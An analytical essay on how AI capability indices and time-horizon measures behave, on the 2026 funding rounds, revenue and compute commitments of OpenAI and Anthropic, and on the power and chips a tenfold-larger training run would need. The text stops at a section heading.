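A combined index such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) avoids the ceiling of any single test because it can include harder tests as models master the easier ones. But the unit of such an index is a convention, as it is for IQ. If every ECI score were replaced with one that doubles for each 10 ECI points, the ranking of the models would stay the same, and a suitably adjusted formula would predict their benchmark results equally well. Yet steady progress on the old scale would become exponential growth on the new one.

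Elo ratings are easier to interpret, because the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol on Artificial Analysis's test of long office projects and about 45 points lower on its test of tasks from 44 occupations. The standard formula predicts that Astra would win 63% of comparisons with Sol on the projects and 44% on the occupational tasks. A win rate does not measure how much better the winner's work is.

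METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) statistically analyzes 228 tasks and 26 models and shows that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model can therefore advance from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

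The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, repeated METR's calculation while allowing for errors in the times people took on the tasks. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The growth rate could still be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks appear shorter than they are.

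### The two breaks in the capability trend

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI puts the rate for models that do not reason at 6 points a year. It also found that training compute grew about fivefold a year. At these rates, a tenfold increase in compute would have accompanied a gain of about 9 points before reasoning models were released and 20 points afterward.

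The ECI shows that total progress did not slow, but it does not show how much larger training runs contributed. Most of the best models from 2023 to 2025 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, and the break in the trend came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, as comparing GPT-4o with o3 illustrates.

The separate breaks at OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025 also explain which company led. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models overtook all the others after the first break, and for a while they nearly always had the best score in the industry. Anthropic's models had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI's before either break, and they again improved faster after both, which allowed Anthropic to catch up and take the lead.

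If both breaks were the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspects, the present rate might continue, but there is no reason to expect a further doubling. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports a more optimistic view. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, METR was assessing the pace of AI research, so its finding is not evidence that larger training runs yield equally good returns.

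The Anthropic data are also too thin to support precise rates. dprkay fitted several lines to METR's chart, which uses Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The largest models, from the Mythos family, gained 27 to 29 points a year, and the smaller ones nearly 35. The two rates cannot both last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that the smaller models are catching up because they are trained on Mythos's answers. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently, but the error bars are wide enough that the apparent acceleration might be noise.

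### Work that a program cannot grade

Most benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so they may overstate the abilities of models that learned from automatic graders. METR addressed this in its update for the last quarter of 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set.

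Some abilities continued to grow exponentially on checkable tasks. Before METR's update, the time horizon had recently been doubling about every four months. Models did worse when the work required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Two tasks are a small sample, but AI would have to design good experiments to speed up AI research.

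A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which drove the gains in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

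Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compares benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He uses estimates that convert ECI scores into 80% METR time horizons (the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time). For the same models, these estimates are 33 times the horizon that OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times Google's. The best models of 1 September should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

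The gap is probably too large to have a single cause, but much of it could arise because some real tasks are impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. Suppose 15% of tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a missing file. To complete 80% of all tasks, the model then has to succeed at 94% of the rest, which it can do only if the tasks are shorter. If a model's 80% horizon is normally a fifth of its 50% horizon, and success follows the S-shaped curve usually fitted to such data, these failures cut the 80% horizon to a fifth of its normal length. If 19% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to less than a thirtieth of its normal length, and if more than 20% are, the model can't complete 80% of tasks at any length.

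A horizon at 80% success is therefore a fragile measure of ability in a real workplace, and Naam's data are better evidence about reliability. A company that needs most jobs done correctly without supervision gets much less from these models than the benchmark trend suggests. His figures include little data from Anthropic, which has published less about its internal use, so they may understate what the best models can do.

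### Why loss and ability indices disagree

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast in February 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a break at that time. The choice of scale cannot explain this. If ability A depended only on loss L, through some smooth curve f, then

dA/dt = f′(L) × dL/dt

f′(L) is the same just before and just after the break, so if L began changing seven times as fast, A would too, whatever the shape of f. The indices must therefore depend on something besides loss, unless the loss chart is misleading or the indices are too noisy to show the break.

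Comparing two older models leads to the same conclusion. GPT-4.5 had a loss about 0.02 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI. At that rate, the 0.12 fall in OpenAI's loss between February and November 2026 would have added 60 points, which is more than four years of progress at 14 points a year and far more than the actual gain.

METR's note of 5 December attributed the mismatch to differences in how well models use extra output tokens. According to Techkoll, the note still describes loss as probably related to intelligence, at least in part, so without those differences one would expect a similar break in the indices.

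Some invented numbers show what this explanation requires. If each fall of 0.01 in loss adds half a point to the index, then before February 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year, the falling loss would have contributed about 1 of the 14 points gained each year. After February, when the loss fell by 0.156 a year, it would have contributed about 8. For the total to stay at 14, the gain from all other sources would have had to drop from 13 points a year to 6 at about the same time. That would be quite a coincidence unless OpenAI had moved chips and researchers from post-training to pretraining, or the easy gains from reasoning were running out.

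The indices may also fail to show a break in the trend. dprkay suggests that they tend to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what current models can do. If people keep making benchmarks slightly too hard for the best models, a sudden jump in ability could look like another ordinary step. When a model solves nearly every problem in a test, as Astra did on FrontierMath Tier 4, the test can no longer distinguish a somewhat better model from a much better one.

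A lower loss may also make a model cheaper to use. Astra, which OpenAI produced in its largest training run, scored 7 points higher than Sol on the Coding Agent Index with a third as many tokens per task. Customers pay for every token, but an index that records only a model's best score doesn't measure this saving.

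## Investment rounds, spending pledges and revenue

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent about two dollars for each dollar of revenue, while Anthropic nearly broke even. Investors were still funding both. Headlines about this funding mix cash with promises, loans and share prices, so the amounts are hard to compare with the cost of a model. Perhaps 2% to 5% of a typical funding round would go to final training runs.

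### How to read a claimed sum

Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI developer has raised $50 billion at a valuation of $500 billion and signed a $200 billion computing deal. The developer may have received only $10 billion in cash. Another $25 billion may arrive in stages, or only if the developer meets conditions. The last $15 billion may be credit from a cloud company for use in its own data centres, and the developer can't use that credit to pay staff or to rent chips from a cheaper supplier. If the developer has also borrowed $5 billion, it has to pay that back with interest.

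The developer has promised to spend the $200 billion, perhaps over ten years, so it is a future cost. The $500 billion valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. New investors paid $50 billion for a tenth of the company, and nobody has paid the other $450 billion.

A valuation can therefore change enormously without affecting what a developer can afford. Anthropic's shares rose from roughly $82 to over $110 in the week to 1 December 2026, around the time they joined a large stock index, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The company had about 18 billion shares, so its valuation rose by about $500 billion, but Anthropic received none of that money.

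The largest sum in the debate was the up to $7 trillion that Sam Altman was seeking to expand the supply of AI chips, as The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024. No investor had committed the money. At the illustration's rental prices, the full amount would have paid for GPT-6's final training run more than 5,000 times. But Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, took the plan to be for chip factories and power plants, which Altman wanted ready before the models that would need them. Alexander expected Altman to fail and ordinary investment to build the same capacity piecemeal over decades.

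### OpenAI's and Anthropic's largest rounds

OpenAI completed its largest funding round on 31 March 2026, raising $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). But Amazon owes $35 billion of its share only if OpenAI goes public, which it plans to do in 2027, or reaches a technological milestone. Unless OpenAI has already reached the milestone, the round has brought in at most $87 billion.

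Some of that money will return to the investors. Briefly's *ChatGPT Maker OpenAI Valued at $852B After Record $122B Funding Round* (2026) reports that Amazon's investment came with an expanded cloud agreement worth a further $100 billion over eight years. At an even pace, OpenAI would pay Amazon $12.5 billion a year, which would equal Amazon's $50 billion investment after four years. OpenAI buys most of its chips from Nvidia. 许's *黄仁勋：AGI已到来！* puts Nvidia's data-centre revenue at $89 billion in one quarter, so Nvidia's investment in OpenAI equals about a month of that revenue.

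These deals give OpenAI real computing power. But an investor who also expects to profit from selling to OpenAI can afford to pay more for its shares, so the price it pays is weaker evidence of the company's value than the price an unconnected investor would pay. OpenAI also had an unused credit facility of about $4.7 billion at the time of the round, according to Converge Digest.

OpenAI was seeking up to $30 billion in its next round from the investment firm Coatue and investors in the United Arab Emirates, Dina (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. By 6 November, investors had wired $11 billion and might add as much as $9 billion more, for a total of up to $20 billion, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

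Anthropic's largest private round was its Series H in May 2026, when it announced $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February (Anthropic, 2026). Of the $65 billion, $15 billion came from large cloud companies that had already committed it, including $5 billion from Amazon (Quartz, 2026). Adding up announced investments may therefore count that $15 billion twice.

In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It set the price at $83, above the range it had first proposed (Anthropic, 2026). Investors bought 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, including extra shares for the banks that handled the sale. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. About $2 billion of the $119.5 billion total went to existing shareholders who sold shares, leaving Anthropic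 with about $117.6 billion before fees.

The table compares these with earlier rounds. The first two come from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026).

| Round | Amount | Valuation | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | |
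| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | $35 billion conditional |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | $15 billion promised earlier |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $11 billion received | $1.25 trillion | Up to $9 billion more possible |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $119.5 billion | About $1.5 trillion | $2 billion went to selling shareholders |

### From a funding round to a training run

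Anthropic had to file an S-1, which describes a company's finances to investors, before it could sell shares to the public. The filing makes it possible to estimate how much of the money from its Series H could be spent on a final training run.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's compute spending for the first half of 2026, when the company had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million. Anthropic therefore spent about $17 billion in total, 53% of it on compute. The share of that compute used for R&D instead of customers has to be guessed. Value the Markets' *OpenAI Secures $110 Billion Funding with Major Tech Partnerships* reports that OpenAI's expanded agreement with Nvidia covered 3 gigawatts of capacity for inference and 2 for training. If Anthropic divides its compute the same way, 40%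 goes to R&D. The last step is to apply the share of R&D compute spending that went to OpenAI's final runs in 2024, about 10%.

| Step | Share of the previous amount | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Series H | | $65 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | 53% | $34 billion |
| R&D compute | 40% | $14 billion |
| Final training runs | 10% | $1.4 billion |

Using MiniMax's share of 23% in the last step gives $3.1 billion. Either amount would pay for at least one run like GPT-6's in the illustration, although Anthropic would have to divide it among all the models it trains. The company could spend far more on one run, but it would have to take the money from experiments or from serving customers.

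Anthropic has hardly needed the money it has raised so far. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that the company had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025. In effect, Anthropic paid for its training runs in early 2026 with money from customers and saved what it raised in its Series H.

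### Commitments to rent and build data centres

A reserve of $131 billion looks less excessive next to Anthropic's spending commitments. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported in September that a draft of the filing listed $518 billion of compute, most of it non-cancellable. After the final version came out in October, The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* counted $637 billion, and Mowshowitz counted about $800 billion. The totals presumably differ because Anthropic signed more contracts in the meantime and readers disagree about which optional or conditional purchases to include.

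The annual cost of the contracts depends on their length as well as their total. InterCapital lists over $100 billion for Amazon over ten years and up to $45 billion for SpaceX until May 2029, so the smaller SpaceX deal may cost more per year. If Anthropic spread $800 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay $80 billion a year. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, or about $40 billion a year. That spending has been growing fourfold a year and on trend would reach $80 billion a year within six months, so the commitments become a problem only if revenue stops growing.

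OpenAI had over $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments in July, according to a report by The Information that Deutscher cites.

The companies that own the data centres have pledged even more. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes buildings, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. It counts a dollar of rent on a 30-year lease the same as a dollar for chips due next spring.

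Adding the developers' commitments to the $3 trillion would count some spending twice. When Anthropic agrees to rent capacity from Amazon, and Amazon agrees to build it, both commitments are for the same data centre. The $3 trillion is also not just for training frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, and those developers use much of their share to serve customers.

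Annual spending is a better guide to the pace of construction. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, including power contracts and data-centre leases for later years. At that rate, $3 trillion would take a little over four years to spend.

### Revenue and losses in 2026

OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, was about $50 billion, although news reports in September 2026 widely gave it as $70 billion. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that the larger figure had been adjusted upwards to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $30, the developer's revenue is $100 if it counts the sale in full and $70 if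 it counts only its own share. The choice doesn't affect profit, because a developer that counts the full $100 also counts the partner's $30 as a cost.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. EconoTimes reports that revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections.

The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. The annualised revenue figure of $50 billion is higher than four times the quarter's $10 billion because revenue rose during the quarter and the annualised figure reflects only its end.

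The table's figure for OpenAI's first quarter comes from a report by The Information, cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic's figures for the first two quarters are calculated from its half-year revenue and its 45% growth between the second and third quarters.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, revenue | $5.7 billion | about $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
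| OpenAI, operating result | −$7.0 billion | Not known | −$10.9 billion |
| Anthropic, revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Anthropic, adjusted operating result | −$0.6 billion | $2.2 billion | $1.8 billion |

OpenAI's loss grew more slowly than its revenue, so its loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.22 to $1.09. The first-quarter loss may follow different accounting rules, so this improvement is uncertain. Anthropic's lead in revenue is partly due to how it accounts for sales through cloud companies' marketplaces, which make up nearly half of its revenue. If Anthropic's method raised OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by the same proportion as it raised OpenAI's annualised revenue, the third-quarter figure would be about $14 billion.

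Anthropic's official net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, one of the largest any company has recorded, but it is close to meaningless as a measure of the business. The company had issued convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. When the shares became more valuable, Anthropic had to record the increase in what it owed as a loss of $72.4 billion, although it paid out no money. The adjusted results make the company look more profitable than it is because they leave out the shares it gives its staff. Including those shares and some non-cash donations turns the first half's adjusted profit of $1.6 billion into an operating loss of $693 million.

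### Whether a model earns back its cost

Dario Amodei has argued that a company with losses of this kind can still be a good business. In a 2025 interview, he gave a hypothetical example in which each model costs ten times as much as the last and brings in revenue of twice its cost the year after training.

| Year | Revenue from the previous model | Cost of the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
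| 2023 | | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Every model in the example is profitable, yet the company's annual loss grows from $0.1 billion to $8 billion in two years. If a model returns r times its cost C, and the next model costs g times as much, the company's result for the year is (r − g) × C. The company can keep training more expensive models and still make a profit, as long as g is less than r.

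This works only if the last and most expensive model also earns back its cost. A developer that has doubled its money on models costing $0.1 billion and $1 billion has made a profit of $1.1 billion, and it loses far more if a $10 billion model fails. Competitors may also overtake a developer that slows down, so that r falls along with g.

Until then, investors have to cover the gap. Alexander compared this to an epidemic, which spreads as long as each patient infects more than one other. AI spending continues to grow if each generation of models attracts enough investment, or reduces costs enough, to make the next one possible. Spending was still growing by that test in 2026. OpenAI raised three times as much in March 2026 as it had a year earlier, even though GPT-5's training run had been smaller than GPT-4.5's.

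Whether OpenAI's models earn back their cost depends on which costs are counted. OpenAI takes in about $4.2 billion a month in revenue. PitchBook (2026) estimates Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, at about 44%. At a similar margin, OpenAI would have about $1.8 billion a month left, enough to pay for GPT-6's final training run in one to three weeks. But final runs are a small part of R&D compute, and OpenAI could not have built the model without the rest.

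A fairer test compares one year's gross profit with the cost of the R&D compute behind the models that earned it. OpenAI's 2026 revenue will be about $35 billion if December is like October and November, which leaves about $15 billion of gross profit at a 44% margin. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, and finds that the company's total compute spending triples each year. If R&D compute spending grows at the same rate, whether gross profit covers it depends on the time between paying for research and selling the result.

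| Delay between spending and revenue | R&D compute to set against 2026 revenue | Gross profit per dollar of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $9 billion | $1.70 |
| 6 months | $16 billion | $1.00 |
| None | $27 billion | $0.60 |

OpenAI's models comfortably repay the cost of their R&D compute if the delay is a year, as in Amodei's example, but only break even if it is six months. The shorter delay seems closer to the truth, since OpenAI released new frontier models in March, June, September and November 2026. These figures also leave out research staff and marketing, and OpenAI's margin may be lower than Anthropic's because most ChatGPT users don't pay. However, the estimates of $27 billion for R&D compute and about $20 billion for serving add up to $47 billion, which is close to the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI reports OpenAI had committed to spending on compute in 2026.

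In the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue also covered the development of its next models, at least before share awards, because revenue had grown faster than compute spending. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year since first reaching an annualised $1 billion, compared with fourfold for compute spending, though revenue growth had slowed to a sevenfold annual rate after July 2025. OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4-fold a year, slightly faster than its compute. The comparison has since worsened for OpenAI, whose annualised revenue in September was only 77% higher than a year earlier.

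None of this shows that larger training runs pay for themselves. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 1e26 FLOP, so it achieved better finances than OpenAI mainly through better methods and moderately sized runs. OpenAI did the larger run, and its revenue was flat in the two months after September. That is a poor start for GPT-6, but two months is too short a time to judge a model. Greg Brockman has said that growth had picked up after GPT-5.6 Sol came out in June, so some customers who wanted a better model may have signed up before Astra appeared.

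### What customers pay for a better model

In October 2026, The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reported that developers were becoming less interested in the most capable models. The article apparently draws on Artificial Analysis's scores and on traffic at OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to about 400 models. According to EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026), the result was that a model that scores 10 points higher for intelligence than another now gets 20% more traffic, compared with nearly 69% more in late 2025.

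Astra led Sol by 6 points on the revised Intelligence Index. If the relationship between score and traffic compounds evenly, a lead of that size was associated with 37% more traffic in late 2025 but is associated with only 12% more now.

A point may not mean the same thing in both estimates, because Artificial Analysis revised its index in September. On the old version, Astra's lead was only 0.3 points. If the new version spreads models further apart, each point represents a smaller real difference, and traffic per point would fall even if developers valued intelligence as much as before.

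An independent check suggests the link is weak, if it exists. The Stochastic Parrot's *Does a model's benchmark score predict how much it's actually used?* (2026), an automated analysis of 26 models, found no detectable relationship between score and use. Its 95% interval for a 10-point lead runs from about 50% less traffic to 49% more, which is consistent with The Information's 20% but not with 69%. But the analysis includes only models that were among the 50 most used on OpenRouter, so it omits unpopular models with low scores. This makes any link between score and use look weaker than it is.

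Selland (2026) found in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* that about 80% of OpenRouter's volume went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens and 3.3% to models priced at $5 or more. Tunguz calculates in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* that the six most popular cheaper models offer about 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. Selland asks whether this is what the business scholar Clayton Christensen called overshooting, where a market leader improves its product beyond what most customers will pay for.

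Traffic is a misleading measure of income, though. If the cheap models cost an average of 30 cents per million tokens and the expensive ones $7, every 100 million tokens of traffic would bring in $24 from the cheap models and $23 from the expensive ones, even though the expensive ones handle only a twenty-fourth as many tokens. Developers who use OpenRouter can also switch to a cheaper model unusually easily, while large companies often buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

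Most of OpenRouter's traffic now comes from agents, which are programs that call a model many times to complete one task. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that their share rose from 19% to 79% in a year, while total weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion. An agent may reread its own work hundreds of times, so its owner has good reason to use a cheap model for routine steps and an expensive one only for the hard parts. A frontier model can therefore lose share while its traffic grows. If its share fell by half in a market 46 times larger, it would still process 23 times as many tokens.

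### Borrowing and the investors' case

The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It also thought share prices still looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI companies earning the profits investors expected.

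Cloud companies used to build data centres mostly with their own profits. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings.

One arrangement at Anthropic shows what the Bank means by circular. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $29 billion of that company's roughly $35 billion of debt. If Anthropic could not pay the rent, Broadcom might have to repay the lenders just as it lost a large customer. Cape Fear Advisors had to piece the arrangement together from the filings of four other companies.

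Investors paying these prices expect revenue to keep growing quickly. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50%. Revenue would have to grow by roughly 50% to 65% a year from the third quarter's annual rate of $67 billion, and it grew by 45% in that quarter alone. But on the same assumptions, a valuation of $1.5 trillion would require about $540 billion to $700 billion of revenue in 2030. PitchBook also estimates that a gross margin below 35%, which is nine points under the current margin, would cut the company's fair value by 70% to 81%.

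Some investors also think spending too little is riskier than spending too much. In late 2025, Amodei said that some competitors were taking on too much risk, and Anthropic bought less computing capacity than OpenAI. Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic underestimated demand and will suffer for it. Anthropic's results since then don't support this, although it has had to sign its large contracts in a hurry. In August, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's case that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute.

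Howard Marks, a co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, thinks people may be underestimating AI's business potential but that spending on infrastructure may take about ten years to pay off, according to EconoTimes. But at the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues used, $100 of AI hardware is worth about $4 after ten years, so an owner of chips has to earn back most of their cost in the first few years.

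## What the next, larger training run would need

A run with ten times GPT-6's compute looks feasible by 2028. With the chips that Nvidia has announced for 2027, it would need about 1 gigawatt of power, which a single large data centre could supply. If each GPT generation used 100 times the compute of the last, as the naming convention assumes, "GPT-6" would be a run of 2e29 FLOP. That would need 12 to 24 gigawatts, and developers are unlikely to have that much power for one run before about 2030. They may run short of new text earlier, which would make a larger run less useful but still possible.

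### The 400,000 chips that Jensen Huang announced

Nvidia's Jensen Huang congratulated OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said another 400,000 GPUs would come online next. According to 박 (2026), in *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다*, he did not say what they were for, when they would start running or whether they were related to Astra. OpenAI uses Nvidia chips both to train models and to serve customers, so the new GPUs could be for either.

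The most they could add to one training run is easy to calculate. If all 400,000 are Blackwell chips like Astra's, and OpenAI connects them to the original 100,000 for 90 days at 40% utilisation:

500,000 chips × 2.5e15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8e6 seconds ≈ 4e27 FLOP

That is five times GPT-6's compute in the 90-day illustration. In 180 days the same chips would perform 8e27 FLOP, ten times GPT-6's compute.

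OpenAI is unlikely to add all the new chips to its training cluster. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that training, experiments and inference each use about a third of AI's power. If OpenAI added a third of the new chips, a 90-day run would have 2.3 times GPT-6's compute. Even a third may be hard to spare, because customers' demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*).

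### Two larger runs in numbers

The table compares the GPT-6 illustration with the two larger runs, assuming 90 days and 40% utilisation for each. It uses the same figures for Rubin Ultra, the chips Nvidia has announced for 2027, as the $360 billion forecast of April 2025. The amounts of text come from the corrected version of Hoffmann's scaling law.

| | GPT-6 (illustration) | Ten times GPT-6 | Hundredfold convention |
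|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 8e26 | 8e27 | 2e29 |
| Blackwell chips | 100,000 | 1 million | 25 million |
| Power for Blackwell racks, before cooling | 0.17 GW | 1.7 GW | 43 GW |
| Rubin Ultra racks | 160 | 1,600 | 40,000 |
| Power for Rubin Ultra racks | 0.1 GW | 1 GW | 24 GW |
| Purchase price of Rubin Ultra racks | $1.9 billion | $19 billion | $480 billion |
| Amortised cost on Rubin Ultra | $0.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $42 billion |
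| Best amount of text (tokens) | 45 trillion | 140 trillion | 670 trillion |

A developer that trains for 180 days instead of 90 needs half as many racks, half the power and half the capital. The amortised cost and the amount of training text stay the same.

A developer should be able to afford the tenfold run, since its racks would cost less than a sixth of what OpenAI raised in March 2026. The larger run would be harder to afford. If final runs remain about a tenth of R&D compute spending, a developer that spends $42 billion on one would spend about $420 billion on R&D compute in total.

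### Power

In August 2024, Epoch AI forecast that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It based this on a study of four constraints: electric power, chip manufacturing, data and latency. Epoch expected developers to reach the limit on power first, then the limit on chip manufacturing. Going further would take new power plants and fast networks between distant data centres.

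Epoch AI later studied power more closely with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. They forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. On Rubin Ultra racks, a training run of 2e29 FLOP would take four and a half months at 16 gigawatts, but a year and a half at 4 gigawatts. The 2024 conclusion therefore still holds if power supply reaches the upper part of the range, or if the chips of 2030 perform much more computation per watt than Rubin Ultra.

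Reaching 4 gigawatts four years after GPT-6 would require the power of the largest training run to grow by a factor of 2.2 each year, close to the past trend, which Epoch describes as more than doubling annually. Reaching 16 gigawatts in the same time would require it to triple each year.

Several developers will want to train at once, so the national power supply also matters. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 by 2030. If a third of that goes to training, developers would share about 17 gigawatts, and a single 16-gigawatt run would use nearly all of it. At the same pace of growth, the data centres would need 500 gigawatts by 2035, which is more electricity than all American users buy today. Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government for eight years, thinks AI companies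 would have to invest much more in energy now to keep growing into the 2030s. The research firm Gartner also thinks that access to power, rather than chips, may hold AI back by 2030 (Amir, 2026, *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*).

### Chips and building time

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Total capacity has grown faster, about 3.3 times a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), partly because sales surged in 2023. The compute of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If both chip sales and training compute keep growing at these rates and runs stay the same length, the share of new chips needed for the largest run will double each year.

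Astra's 100,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, are a small share of the world's supply. Broadcom alone shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The tenfold run would need the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, a little more than Broadcom shipped that quarter. Getting them would be difficult less because the world makes too few chips than because most are already in use. The run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 31 quarters of shipments at that rate, so chip manufacturing would also have to grow a great deal.

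New chips also take years to install. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects developers to have installed only a fraction of their Rubin Ultra racks by the end of 2028, and not most of them until 2029, or perhaps late 2028 if they hurry. On this schedule, a developer could have 1,600 racks in 2028 but probably not 40,000. It could avoid the wait by using Blackwell chips, but it would need 1.7 gigawatts instead of 1.

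The buildings for a tenfold run are already under construction. By the end of 2027, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be able to perform 8e27 FLOP in less than two months.

### Links between chips and sites

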